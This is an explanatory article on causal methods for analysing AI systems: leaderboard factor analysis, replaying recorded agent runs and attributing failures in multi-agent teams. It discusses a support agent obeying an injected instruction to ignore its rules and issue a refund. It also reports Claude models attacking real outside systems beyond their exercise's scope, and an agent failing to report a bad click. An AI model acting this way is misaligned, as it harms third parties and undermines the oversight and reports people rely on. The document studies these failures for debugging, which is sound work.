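An arrow from one capability to another means that changing the first would change the second, but nobody can directly set a model's general problem solving. Developers can only change things like the training data, which usually affects several capabilities. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it remains unclear what intervening on a factor would mean in practice. They point out that fine-tuning on maths often makes a model worse at other tasks, so it doesn't change the maths factor alone.

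The second factor is called "instruction following", but it gives a weight of 0.77 to MATH as well as 0.93 to IFEval, with smaller negative weights on BBH, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MuSR. If fine-tuning raises a model's MATH score by 10 points and leaves its other scores unchanged, this factor rises by 7.7 points, although the model follows instructions no better than before. To raise the maths factor through the same MATH gain while holding the second factor and the other four benchmarks constant, a developer would have to lower the IFEval score by about 8 points.

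Shared training data could also produce an arrow between two factors when neither affects the other. Suppose many people fine-tune on a popular dataset that contains both instructions and maths problems. Scores for the two skills would rise together, even if learning to follow instructions did nothing for maths. The method assigns each independent source to one factor, so it would represent the dataset's effect on the other factor as an arrow between them. Jin and colleagues note that their model does not allow for factors that are correlated without one affecting the other.

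### A selected sample

Controlling for the base model removes differences that arose in pretraining, but people still choose which base model to fine-tune and for what purpose. Jin and colleagues estimated the average effect of fine-tuning after adjusting for pretraining compute, and found gains of 13.9 points on IFEval and 3.7 on MATH, and a loss of 4.4 on MMLU-Pro. They warn that these are causal effects only if different base models received similar kinds of fine-tuning. If people preferred Qwen for maths projects, for example, Qwen would seem to benefit more from fine-tuning in general.

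Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, doubts that published models form a population in the usual statistical sense, partly because the available models change quickly and are released selectively. Selective release can also distort the relations between capabilities. If people upload a model only when it is good at either maths or instruction following, the two abilities will look negatively related among uploaded models, as in the earlier example of failed agent tasks. Many leaderboard entries are also near-duplicates. An earlier study that Kearns describes kept only 591 of 3,862 models after removing redundant ones, so the number of entries can greatly overstate the amount of evidence.

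### What the factors measure

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. For a mathematical ability, scores on different maths benchmarks should correlate with one another, and more strongly than with scores on, for example, history questions. The leaderboard has only one benchmark devoted to maths and one devoted to instruction following, so its data can't be used to check the construct validity of either factor in this way.

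Kearns examined the scores of 4,395 leaderboard models on 19 BBH tasks. In a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation shared across the tasks, and it tended to be higher in larger models. Kearns argues that this apparent general ability is a proxy for size. When Kearns included model size in the analysis and assumed that scores rise along an S-shaped curve, three main factors emerged, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%.

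The evidence for the proxy explanation is weaker than it looks, because the S-shaped curve without model size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%). The dominant factor therefore seems to depend mostly on assuming that scores rise in a straight line. A correlation with size would also be expected if larger models really have more general ability. Kearns cautions that none of these analyses supports causal conclusions.

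The link between instruction following and maths has a similar problem. Jin and colleagues suggest that instruction following helps because maths benchmarks require answers in a particular format. If so, a model that already solves the problems but formats its answers wrongly would score higher after instruction training without becoming better at maths. Researchers could test this by regrading the same answers while ignoring their format.

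## Rerunning an agent's recorded run to find the step that mattered

Comparisons across thousands of models describe averages, but a developer whose agent has made a serious mistake wants to know which step of that particular run mattered. Although nobody can go back to the original run, agents often leave a log of everything they read and did. The developer can use this log to recreate the agent as it was before a chosen step, restart it with or without a change, and see how the run ends.

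This is an experiment on the copy. The developer makes the change directly and can repeat the rerun a hundred times, so confounding is not a concern. The result applies to the original run only if the copy behaves as the original would have.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call caused the harm, but the agent had decided on the refund one step earlier. Language models have often been wrong when asked to identify the responsible step from such transcripts. Shah cites a best accuracy of about 14% on Who&When, a benchmark for this task.

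### The run as a causal model

Shah writes a run as a structural causal model:

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

Before step k the agent is in state s_k, which contains its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the history so far. The language model draws an action a_k according to its probabilities in that state, and the environment returns an observation o_k. At the end, a scoring rule chosen by the developer gives the run an outcome y between 0 and 1. Shah defines five interventions on a step:

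- do_resample draws the action again from the same model in the same state.
- do_action forces a particular action.
- do_observation replaces the result that the tool returned.
- do_context edits the history that the agent sees.
- do_policy switches to a different language model from that step on.

Each rerun keeps the recorded actions before step k and lets the agent decide everything after it again. A single rerun shows little, so Shah runs each intervention many times and reports the share of reruns that end badly, with a confidence interval.

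Redrawing a step changes only the random sampling. *CausalFlow* (2026) instead replaces a suspect step with a corrected one and checks whether the run then succeeds. The two methods can disagree. If an agent misreads a certain date every time it sees it, redrawing that step will never make the run succeed, but correcting the date might.

### The latest step that still matters

Suppose the support agent decides to issue a refund 40% of the time when it receives the manipulative message, and looking up the order doesn't affect this decision. In the recorded run, it issued the refund.

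| Step redrawn | Reruns that end in a refund | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 40% | 0.60 |
| Deciding to refund | 40% | 0.60 |
| Calling the refund tool | 100% | 0 |
| Writing the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

The lookup appears to matter as much as the decision, because redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it. The agent makes its decision again after each new lookup, and 60% of the time it decides differently. Shah's rule is to pick the latest step whose effect is distinguishable from zero. Here that is the decision, the last point at which the agent might have avoided the refund.

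The step the rule picks can depend on the number of reruns. If the agent had a 2% chance of backing out when it called the refund tool, 20 reruns from that step would produce no rescues about two-thirds of the time. 2,000 reruns would produce about 40 rescues, and the rule would pick the tool call instead, even though redrawing it almost never helps. The size of each effect is therefore worth checking as well as the step the rule picks.

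### Two steps that fail together

The rule also identifies only one step when two are equally responsible. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each independently goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn. Both went wrong in the recorded run. If the agent redraws both, the probability of failure is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the total effect is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91.

Redrawing from the first step redraws both steps and has an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the second step leaves the first one wrong, so the run fails with probability 0.3 and the effect is 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, well above the total. The latest-step rule would pick the second step only because it came later.

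The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, avoids the double counting. Start with a run in which the agent redraws both steps, then fix the steps at their original, faulty actions one at a time. If the first step comes first in this process, fixing it raises the probability of failure from 0.09 to 0.3. If it comes second, fixing it raises the probability from 0.3 to 1. Its Shapley value is the average of the two increases:

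½[(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455

The second step has the same value by symmetry, and the two add up to the total of 0.91.

A run with 20 steps has about a million combinations of fixed and redrawn steps, so Shah estimates the values from a random sample of orders. Some combinations may make little sense in a real run. For example, fixing a later step while redrawing an earlier one could force the agent to refund order 1234 after a new lookup returned a different order.

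Shah tested the methods against known answers only on small synthetic models. In a three-step model where only the middle step mattered, the latest-step rule picked that step. In the two-step failure, the estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and roughly zero for a third step that had no influence. These tests show that the calculations work when the causal model is right, but real agents have longer runs and messier tools.

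### Reruns of a real incident

Anthropic used reruns in 2026 to investigate incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. A configuration error had given the exercises internet access they were not meant to have. In one incident, a research model attacked several outside parties, then recognised the name of a real company and stopped. A reader of the transcript might conclude that this model reliably stops when it learns that a target is real.

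The investigators restarted the model from that point many times and let it take up to ten more actions.

| Change before the restart | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company's details edited to look fictitious | 0% |
| Neutral statement added to the model's reasoning | 14% |
| Statement that the environment is simulated | 0% |
| Statement that the environment is real | 100% |

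The first row suggests that the original outcome was lucky. It is also the right baseline for the edited company details, because the investigators chose this point knowing that the model had stopped there. The retraining experiments of Nadkarni and colleagues needed an unedited rerun for the same reason. The neutral statement acts as a placebo, since adding any text to the model's reasoning may change what it does next. The effects of the last two statements should therefore be measured from the neutral statement's 14%.

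The 5.5% figure covers only ten actions. If every further ten actions gave the model another independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within a hundred actions about 43% of the time. But if whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, it might carry on indefinitely. Anthropic did not know which was more likely.

A Claude model generated the tool results in these reruns, so the copy's environment differed slightly from the original's. The transcript also contained many harmful actions from before the restart, which may have made the model more likely to continue. Reruns of another incident, involving Claude Mythos 5, support this. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped that model 90% of the time when it came right before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

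### Fresh luck and the original luck

Rerunning the agent from a given point with fresh randomness shows how often it fails from there, which answers an interventional question. Answering a counterfactual question requires keeping the chance events of the original run. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, point out that research on language models often uses the terms "interventional" and "counterfactual" loosely.

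Suppose an agent that is about to delete a file asks for permission 30% of the time, and a warning in its prompt would raise this to 50%. In the recorded run there was no warning and the agent did not ask. We want to know whether it would have asked in that run if the warning had been there. In fresh reruns with the warning, the agent asks 50% of the time, but that figure does not account for the evidence that the random sampling in the recorded run favoured not asking.

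Out of 100 such situations, the agent asks in 30 without the warning and in 50 with it. If the warning never stops the agent from asking, it prompts 20 requests in the 70 cases where the agent would not have asked, so the answer is 20/70, or 29%. At the other extreme, the warning might stop the agent from asking in all 30 cases where it would have asked and prompt it to ask in 50 of the other 70, which gives 50/70, or 71%. No number of experiments can narrow this range, as with the coding agent's skipped tests.

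Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show how the answer depends on the way chance enters. Applied to an agent with four possible actions, their example looks like this:

| Action | Original probability | Probability after a change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 0% |
| B | 25% | 25% |
| C | 30% | 25% |
| D | 20% | 50% |

The agent originally chose B. One way to make such a choice is to lay the actions end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, then pick a random point and take the action it falls on. If the actions are in the order A, B, C, D, the point must have fallen between 0.25 and 0.50. After the change, C occupies that stretch, so the agent would have chosen C. If the order is A, B, D, C, D occupies the stretch instead, and the agent would have chosen D. Both orders produce the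 right probabilities before and after the change, but they give different answers about what the agent would have done in this run.

The first answer is also strange, because the change made C less likely and left B as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule out such cases with a condition called counterfactual stability. If the original choice was i, the counterfactual choice can be a different choice j only if the change multiplied j's probability by a larger factor than i's. Under this condition, the agent in the example would have either stayed with B or switched to D.

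The Gumbel-max construction satisfies this condition. For each option i it draws a random number u_i between 0 and 1, computes the noise term g_i = −log(−log u_i), and picks the option with the largest value of

log p_i + g_i

where p_i is the option's probability. The noise terms follow what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, and this procedure picks each option with exactly the probability p_i. The counterfactual then follows as it did for the driver with two routes. The analyst draws sets of noise terms, keeps those that lead to the original choice, and sees which option has the largest total once each p_i takes its value after the change. (There is also a direct method that wastes no draws.)

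Many sets of noise terms fit the original choice, so the answer is again a probability. In the example, the agent would have stayed with B 77% of the time and switched to D the other 23%. For the file-deleting agent, the construction gives the lower figure of 29%. No data can test the assumption that the noise is Gumbel.

A counterfactual also depends on the model of the agent's surroundings. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis and learned a treatment policy from records that omitted glucose and diabetes. Their counterfactuals implied that 10% of the patients had died but would probably have lived under the new policy. The policy was actually worse than the original treatment. When they examined one of these patients, they found that it would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

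### The same noise in another language model

Ravfogel and colleagues apply the construction to text one token at a time. They infer noise terms that could have produced a recorded text, then reuse them in an altered version of the language model. With the same noise terms, the unaltered model would reproduce the text exactly, so every difference is due to the alteration. If they sampled with fresh noise instead, the text would differ even without an alteration.

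In one test, the researchers edited GPT2-XL, an older open model, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. They then compared continuations of 500 randomly chosen Wikipedia openings, which the edit should have left alone. The original and counterfactual texts differed by about 10–15%, measured by the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. In 75 texts that had placed the Louvre in Paris, the edited model switched to Rome 54.6% of the time and kept Paris the rest of the time. Even texts that switched correctly often changed in other ways, because one different word alters the probabilities of all the words after it.

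This makes shared noise less useful for long agent runs. Once the two versions of an agent have opened different files, the noise for the 900th token applies to unrelated sentences. Developers who run their own models could record the actual random numbers instead of assuming Gumbel noise, but the answer might then depend on arbitrary details such as the order of the tokens in the sampling program. Reruns with new random numbers are usually more useful for deciding what to fix, because the agent's next run will also use new random numbers.

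### When the copy differs from the original

Agents can act differently from run to run even when the task and the tools' responses stay the same. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 tasks, with simulated tools that always gave the same result for the same request. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools used and 0.69 for the details of the requests. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time.

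Agents completed the tasks correctly in 77% of all runs. On a task with that success rate, restarting a failed run from the beginning would succeed 77% of the time without any repair. A useless repair tried once would therefore probably appear to work.

Fixing the random seed, the number that starts a program's sequence of random draws, often does not make a model hosted by a provider repeat its output. According to Shah, the output can vary even when the model is set to always pick the most probable token, partly because the arithmetic depends on how many other requests the computer is processing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, and none of four calls reproduced the earlier answer. All 34 calls did so with a model on a system they controlled. Four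 calls is a tiny sample, and the provider may have ignored the seed. Researchers can estimate how often reruns fail without getting identical answers, but only if the model's probabilities have stayed the same.

A developer may no longer have access to the original model if the provider has updated or withdrawn it. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agent runs, treats running a prompt again a month later as a new experiment. If the developer has to use a successor model, the rerun shows what the successor would do from the step where the rerun starts.

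The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores each of the model's answers with a fingerprint of the full request, and returns the stored answer when the same request comes up again. This reproduces a run exactly, but if a change leads to a new request, there is no stored answer to return. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) takes some steps from the record and runs the others live. On six recorded failures with simulated models, its tests failed when the faulty code was in place and passed once the code had a safeguard.

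Tools also make reruns harder. A copy of the support agent must not issue a second refund, so Shah excludes real tools with side effects and uses mock versions. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that a fixed list of tool responses is not enough if the agent makes a different request, and that the simulated tools must be reset between attempts. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, add that a text log cannot restore hidden state or undo changes in outside services.

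Editing only the log can also measure a different effect from the intended one. Suppose an agent deleted a file by mistake at step 3. If the developer removes the mistake from the history but leaves the file missing, the rerun measures the effect of seeing the mistake, and the agent will find the file gone with no record of deleting it. To measure the mistake's whole effect, the developer has to restart from before the deletion or restore the file as well.

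A rerun can differ from the original run because the saved state left something out. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random, using a fixed program in place of a language model. The restored states matched the saved ones byte for byte, but their continuations differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Saving this position as well removed every difference.

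Comparing the copies with one another, or comparing final grades, would have missed the problem. Five copies of each state always agreed because they all started from the same wrong position, and the final grades matched in every case because the program retried failed calls until they worked. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to compare an unedited copy with the original continuation, step by step, and report how often the two agree. None of the rerun methods they examined, including Shah's, reported this figure. Their own test involved no language model, so it doesn't show how much such a mismatch would change an agent's decisions.

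## Tracing a failure to one agent among several

When a team of agents fails, the developer has to decide which step mattered and which agent to repair. Several agents may have contributed to the same mistake. For example, one might download last year's sales figures, a second might overlook the date, and a third might report the wrong total.

The best-known benchmark for this task is Who&When, the source of the 14% accuracy that Shah cites. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built it from 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Of these, 126 come from teams that an algorithm designed for individual questions, and have at most ten steps. The other 58 have up to 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team in which an Orchestrator directs agents such as WebSurfer, which operates a browser. Three experts divided up the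 logs, named the responsible agent and the decisive step in each, and checked one another's work. Agent accuracy is the share of logs for which a method names the same agent as the experts, and step accuracy is the share for which it names the same step.

### What the labels claim

Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ^(i,t) be the run that results from correcting agent i's action at step t. The benchmark calls an error decisive if correcting it turns failure into success:

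Δ_{i,t}(τ) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0, and 0 otherwise

If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts.

This is a counterfactual claim, and the log records only the run that failed. An annotator can visit a website that an agent opened and confirm that the agent misread it, but can only predict whether the team would otherwise have succeeded. The experts spent 84 hours on the labels and marked 15–30% of them as uncertain. They discussed these until they agreed, but agreement doesn't show that the correction would have worked.

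The definition is also vague about what happens after the correction. Zhang, Yin and colleagues assume that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If all the agents act correctly after step 2, the correction at step 2 also gets credit for avoiding every later mistake. If the agents continue as they normally would, the task may succeed in one rerun and fail in another, even with the same correction.

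The experts' instructions differed from the formula by telling them to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, and then that agent's first mistake. Suppose a planner makes a small error at step 2 and a programmer makes a glaring one at step 6, and correcting either would save the run. An expert following the instructions would choose the programmer, although the planner is the answer under the formula.

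In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-examined 29 of the Magentic-One logs and considered 14 of the labels doubtful. In seven cases they found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones, so low scores on this benchmark probably reflect doubtful labels as well as errors by the judges.

### Judging from the log alone

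The simplest method gives a language model the whole log and asks which agent caused the failure and at which step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, which they also gave the correct answer to the task. It named the right agent in about 55% of logs. It named the right step in 12.5% of the logs from algorithm-designed teams and 5.3% of those from Magentic-One, compared with 19.1% and 4.2% for random guessing. When GPT-4o instead read the log one step at a time and stopped at the first apparent mistake, its step accuracy rose to 25.5% and 7.0%, but its agent accuracy fell to about 35%.

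Some of the model's errors came from miscounting steps. When Ma, Zhang and colleagues repeated the whole-log test, GPT-4o sometimes gave a step number larger than the number of steps in the log. Numbering each step in the log raised step accuracy from 15.3% to 40.5% on the algorithm-designed teams and from 6.0% to 20.7% on Magentic-One.

*Abduct, Act, Predict* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) asks the judge to infer why an agent took a suspicious action, specify a better one, and predict the three to five turns that would follow. The judge then names the earliest step whose correction seems to make the task succeed. With the open model gpt-oss-120b, step accuracy was 47.5% on the algorithm-designed teams, compared with 16.7% for a plain prompt, and 29.3% on Magentic-One, compared with 12.1%. An AI system did about 95% of the work for the paper.

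The new prompt also numbered the steps. Removing the numbers lowered accuracy on the algorithm-designed teams to 17.8%, close to the plain prompt's. Removing only the prediction stage lowered accuracy by 7 points on those teams and by 12 points on Magentic-One. Imagining the correction therefore seems to help, although the 12-point difference on Magentic-One is only seven logs. The method never reruns the agents, so its prediction can be wrong for the same reasons as an annotator's.

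Other methods build a causal graph from the log. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, draw an arrow from one step to another if the second uses the first's output, and then reverse every arrow. The reversed arrows are useful for tracing a bad result back to its source, but they point from effect to cause. In the paper's own example, an agent collects poor data, which causes the agent that analyses it to fail, so causation runs in the same direction as the data. If the reversed arrow were causal, repairing the analyst would improve the data it had received, and repairing the collector would not help the analyst.

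The method then scores each agent by multiplying its Shapley value by the improvement in a simulation where that agent works normally. To find the step that caused the failure, it uses causal discovery, which infers causal arrows from patterns of statistical independence. For instance, if two variables are correlated but become independent once a third is held fixed, there is usually no direct arrow between them. The algorithm describes each step by features such as difficulty and timing, tests for such independences, and ranks the steps by their estimated effect on failure. Its theoretical guarantee requires, in effect, that a summary of the task and the agents' settings captures all confounding. The paper reports step accuracy of up to 36.2%, which measures agreement with human labels and doesn't test whether the arrows are correct.

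*DeFA* (2026) also uses dependencies between steps to guide the judge. A dependency shows that one step could have influenced another, but not that changing the earlier step would have saved the run. AgentLocate (2026) defines the decisive step counterfactually, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that its judge reasons about the correction without carrying it out.

### Labels made by intervention

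In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) create labels by changing runs. For each failed run, a language model that knows the correct answer proposes a small correction to the first step, and the agents continue from there. If they still fail, the procedure moves to the next step. The first step whose correction leads to success becomes the label. For successful runs, the researchers corrupt an action at a randomly chosen step and label that step if the run then fails. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on more than 2,000 labelled runs. This model judges new logs by reading them, without intervening.

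The published algorithm tries each correction only once and doesn't compare the result with an unedited rerun. Suppose the real mistake is at the eleventh step, and restarting from any earlier step would succeed 10% of the time by luck. The search tries the ten earlier steps first, so the probability that it stops too early is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failed runs, all made by injecting an error into a successful run and changing its outcome (*ReCast*, 2026). Its creators know where they put each error, so no annotator has to guess. However, injected errors can leave traces that reveal their location. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of the benchmark, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the injected error. A method with no understanding of the failure could therefore find the error 99.7% of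 the time by choosing the last step with any reasoning.

### Which scores are comparable

The table gives step accuracy on the original Who&When logs.

| Method | Judge | Algorithm-designed teams (126 logs) | Magentic-One (58 logs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| Step by step | GPT-4o | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Whole log, numbered steps | GPT-4o | 40.5% | 20.7% |
| Whole log, numbered steps and annotators' instructions | GPT-5 | 45.8% | 23.6% |
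| AgenTracer | Trained 8B model | 42.9% | 20.7% |
| Abduct, Act, Predict | gpt-oss-120b | 47.5% | 29.3% |

The first five rows are comparable because they use the same logs and labels, and the judge saw the correct answer in each. It is unclear whether Abduct, Act, Predict did the same. Another experiment in that paper, apparently with the same prompt, gave figures of 43.8% and 23.1%.

With 58 logs, a score near 25% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the last four rows can't be ranked reliably on Magentic-One. AgenTracer found the right step in 12 of these logs, as many as GPT-4o with numbered steps and two more than Claude Sonnet 4 in AgenTracer's own comparison. All the judges in the table date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger models may do better.

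Many newer results do not fit in this table because they use different sets of logs or scoring rules. DeFA pools all 184 logs. Using the step-by-step method, its three judge models found the exact step 22–27% of the time and came within three steps about 60% of the time. According to *CatchBench* (2026), the debugging toolkit AgentDebugX counts an answer as correct only if both the agent and the step are right. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes attribution on the single-agent runs in Who&When Pro as nearly saturated, so it tests only the multi-agent text runs.

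Zhang, Yin and colleagues found that judges were more useful for totals across many logs. All three of their methods correctly identified WebSurfer as the Magentic-One agent with the largest number of decisive errors. But such totals may mainly reflect how often each agent acts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a similar problem in a benchmark of attacks on agents. Responses from outside services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but 84.6% of the tasks had placed the attack there, so the high share didn't show a special weakness.

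### When several repairs work

DoVer treats the judge's answer as a hypothesis and tests it. It divides a run into trials, each with a plan and the attempt to carry it out. For each trial, a language model identifies a suspected mistake and writes a better instruction or plan. DoVer then restores the team's saved state at that point, inserts the edit and lets the team continue. It does this three times. The published Who&When logs did not contain enough information to restore the runs, so Ma, Zhang and colleagues repeated the tasks and studied the new failures.

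The researchers consider a hypothesis validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed, and refuted if fewer than two succeed and the agents follow the edit at least twice but make little progress. On the harder of two sets of questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, 16 of 99 hypotheses were validated, 5 partially validated and 21 refuted. The other 57 were inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the edit. On the easier set, 22 of 63 were validated and 18 were inconclusive. Some edits failed because WebSurfer could not jump to the bottom of a page or read PDFs. After the researchers fixed these problems, DoVer solved three tasks that had been inconclusive.

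A successful edit shows that the run could be rescued at that point, but not that the original step was a mistake. The model that writes the edit has the correct answer and may supply a hint that no agent could have been expected to find. The reported tests also lack unedited restarts from the same points, so some of the successes may be due to luck. DoVer did better than two methods that ask the model to criticise its own final answer, and those methods rescued none of the 26 failed runs in the harder set. But they started from the end of the run, so they can't serve as a control.

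Ma, Zhang and colleagues found that several different edits can each make the same failed task succeed. In one log, a team of agents had to find a picture in a NASA archive. It scrolled through the archive, then tried a calendar, and later guessed at web addresses. Telling WebSurfer to search by date during the first trial made the task succeed, but better use of the calendar might have worked too. During the second trial, the Orchestrator told WebSurfer to click a control that didn't exist, and WebSurfer clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem. Both agents made a mistake, and it is hard to say which was responsible for the failure.

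Two mistakes can combine in different ways:

| | Neither corrected | Only the first corrected | Only the second corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either repair is enough | Failure | Success | Success | Success |
| Both repairs are needed | Failure | Failure | Failure | Success |

In the first row, both errors are decisive, and the benchmark attributes the failure to the earlier one by convention. In the second row, neither agent's error is decisive. DoVer might wrongly refute both hypotheses in such a case, because it tests each edit separately. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows a run to have several failure-inducing steps. When several repairs are possible, a developer can pick the easiest one or the one most likely to help in future runs.

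### Effects that pass through other agents

Changing one agent's action may help only because another agent responds differently. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) defines the part of an action's effect that passes through chosen agents.

Suppose a planner chooses a software library, and a programmer looks at the project and decides whether to test it. The table gives the percentage of the customer's requirements that the program meets.

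| | Programmer skips tests | Programmer runs tests |
|---|---|---|
| Old library | 10 | 50 |
| New library | 30 | 90 |

In the recorded run, the planner chose the old library, the programmer skipped the tests, and the program scored 10. Assume for now that the programmer would have run the tests if the planner had chosen the new library. The program would then have scored 90, so the total counterfactual effect of choosing the new library is 90 − 10 = 80 points.

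The programmer-specific effect involves three worlds:

1. The planner chooses the new library, and the programmer responds by running tests.
2. Everything happens as recorded.
3. The planner chooses the old library, as in world 2, but the programmer runs tests, as in world 1.

The effect is the score in world 3 minus the recorded score, or 50 − 10 = 40 points. If the planner acted again later, world 3 would copy those later actions from world 2.

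*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides the total effect between the agents and the environment. The total agent-specific effect is calculated by letting all agents' later actions change while keeping the original action as recorded. In this example it is again 40, because only the programmer acts later.

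The state-specific effect changes the library but keeps the programmer's action as recorded, which gives 30 − 10 = 20. The two effects add up to only 60, because tests are worth 60 points with the new library and 40 with the old one. The paper therefore uses a reverse state-specific effect. This starts from world 1 and switches the project back to the old library while the programmer still runs tests, so it equals 50 − 90 = −40. The general result is:

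total effect = total agent-specific effect − reverse state-specific effect

Here, 80 = 40 − (−40), so the programmer's response and the change to the project each account for 40 points. The division depends partly on the order of the changes. If we changed the project first, it would account for 20 points and the programmer's response for 60.

With more agents, the method uses Shapley values to divide the agents' part of the effect among them. It divides the environment's part among the successive states according to how much knowing the chance events at each state would reduce uncertainty about the effect.

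In a simulated case of sepsis, a clinician and an AI system treated a patient unsuccessfully. Overriding the AI's recommendation at step 10 would have given the treatment an 82% chance of success. About 37 percentage points of this effect would have come from the later decisions of the clinician and the AI, and about 45 from changes in the patient's condition.

The environment can also greatly affect how well coding agents perform. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a benchmark in which agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each repair from a correct version of the project, but only 36.5% when they started from the project as earlier repairs had left it.

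### Why the data do not determine these effects

The example assumed that we knew how the programmer would have responded in that run, but usually we don't. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that even the average agent-specific effect over many runs is not identified in general when the outcome comes at least two steps after the action. Experiments on the system don't remove this difficulty.

To see why, suppose chance events break the program in half of all runs, whichever library the planner chooses. The programmer runs tests only when the program is broken, and testing always repairs it, so every run succeeds with either library. But in world 3, the project uses the old library while the programmer acts as it would have with the new one.

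If the same chance events break the program with both libraries, the programmer tests every broken program in world 3 and all runs succeed, so the programmer-specific effect is zero. If the program breaks with the new library only in the runs where it works with the old one, the programmer never tests the broken programs in world 3 and half the runs fail, so the effect is −50 percentage points. An experiment would give the same results in both cases, because each run uses only one library.

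Noise monotonicity is an assumption that selects one of these answers. It requires the possible values of each variable to have a known order, and a larger chance term u never to move the variable down that order:

if u₁ < u₂, then f(causes, u₁) ≤ f(causes, u₂)

In the example, let "broken" come before "working", and let u be a random number between 0 and 1. Noise monotonicity then requires that, with either library, the program is broken when u is below 0.5 and working when it is above. The same chance events therefore break it with both libraries, and the effect is zero. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that noise monotonicity, with a known order for every variable, identifies the counterfactual effects. They also assume that the chance terms of different variables are independent. This assumption would fail if one service outage disrupted several agents.

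The answer depends on the order we choose, as it did when we laid an agent's possible actions end to end on a line. We cannot tell from the observed data which order is right, because for any order there is a noise-monotonic model that reproduces the data exactly. An agent's choice between searching the web, opening a file and asking for help also has no natural order, unlike a patient's condition, which can be ranked from worse to better.

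Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the consequences in a simulation of six agents moving through a network. Using the wrong order could cause large errors in the estimated effects. Reversing the correct order caused much smaller errors, as expected, because the same values stay paired across worlds.

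## Telling influence between agents from resemblance in observed populations

The developer of a team of agents knows which agents read which outputs. But on a public forum, thousands of agents with different owners read and answer one another, and an analyst sees little more than their posts. If two agents that interact also behave alike, one may have influenced the other, or they may already have been alike before they interacted.

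### Effects that depend on the other agents

Influence between agents is a form of interference, which the adjustment formula assumes is absent. Suppose the owners of agents A and B can each add a request for politeness to their agent's prompt. The table shows how many of every 100 comments A writes are hostile.

| | B has no request | B has the request |
|---|---|---|
| A has no request | 20 | 8 |
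| A has the request | 10 | 6 |

The request in A's prompt removes 10 of A's hostile comments if B's prompt has no request, but only 2 if it has one, because a polite B gives A less to react to. The effect of the request on A therefore depends on whether B's prompt contains it too. B's request also reduces A's hostile comments, by 12 if A has no request and by 4 if it has one.

Randomisation doesn't remove this difficulty. If a separate coin toss decides whether each agent gets the request, A averages 8 hostile comments with it and 14 without it. The difference of 6 is the effect of giving A the request, averaged over whether the other agent also gets it. Giving the request to both agents rather than neither would cut A's total from 20 to 6, a difference of 14.

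With n agents, each agent has 2ⁿ potential outcomes, which is more than a billion for 30 agents. Researchers usually assume that only a few other agents affect each agent, such as those whose posts it has read.

### The reflection problem

In 1993 the economist Charles Manski asked whether data can reveal how strongly people respond to the average behaviour of their group. According to Shalizi and Thomas's *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (2010), he concluded that data can't do so without strong assumptions about the form of the relationship, and perhaps not even with them. Manski compared the problem to watching a person and their mirror image move together and trying to work out which causes the other's movements.

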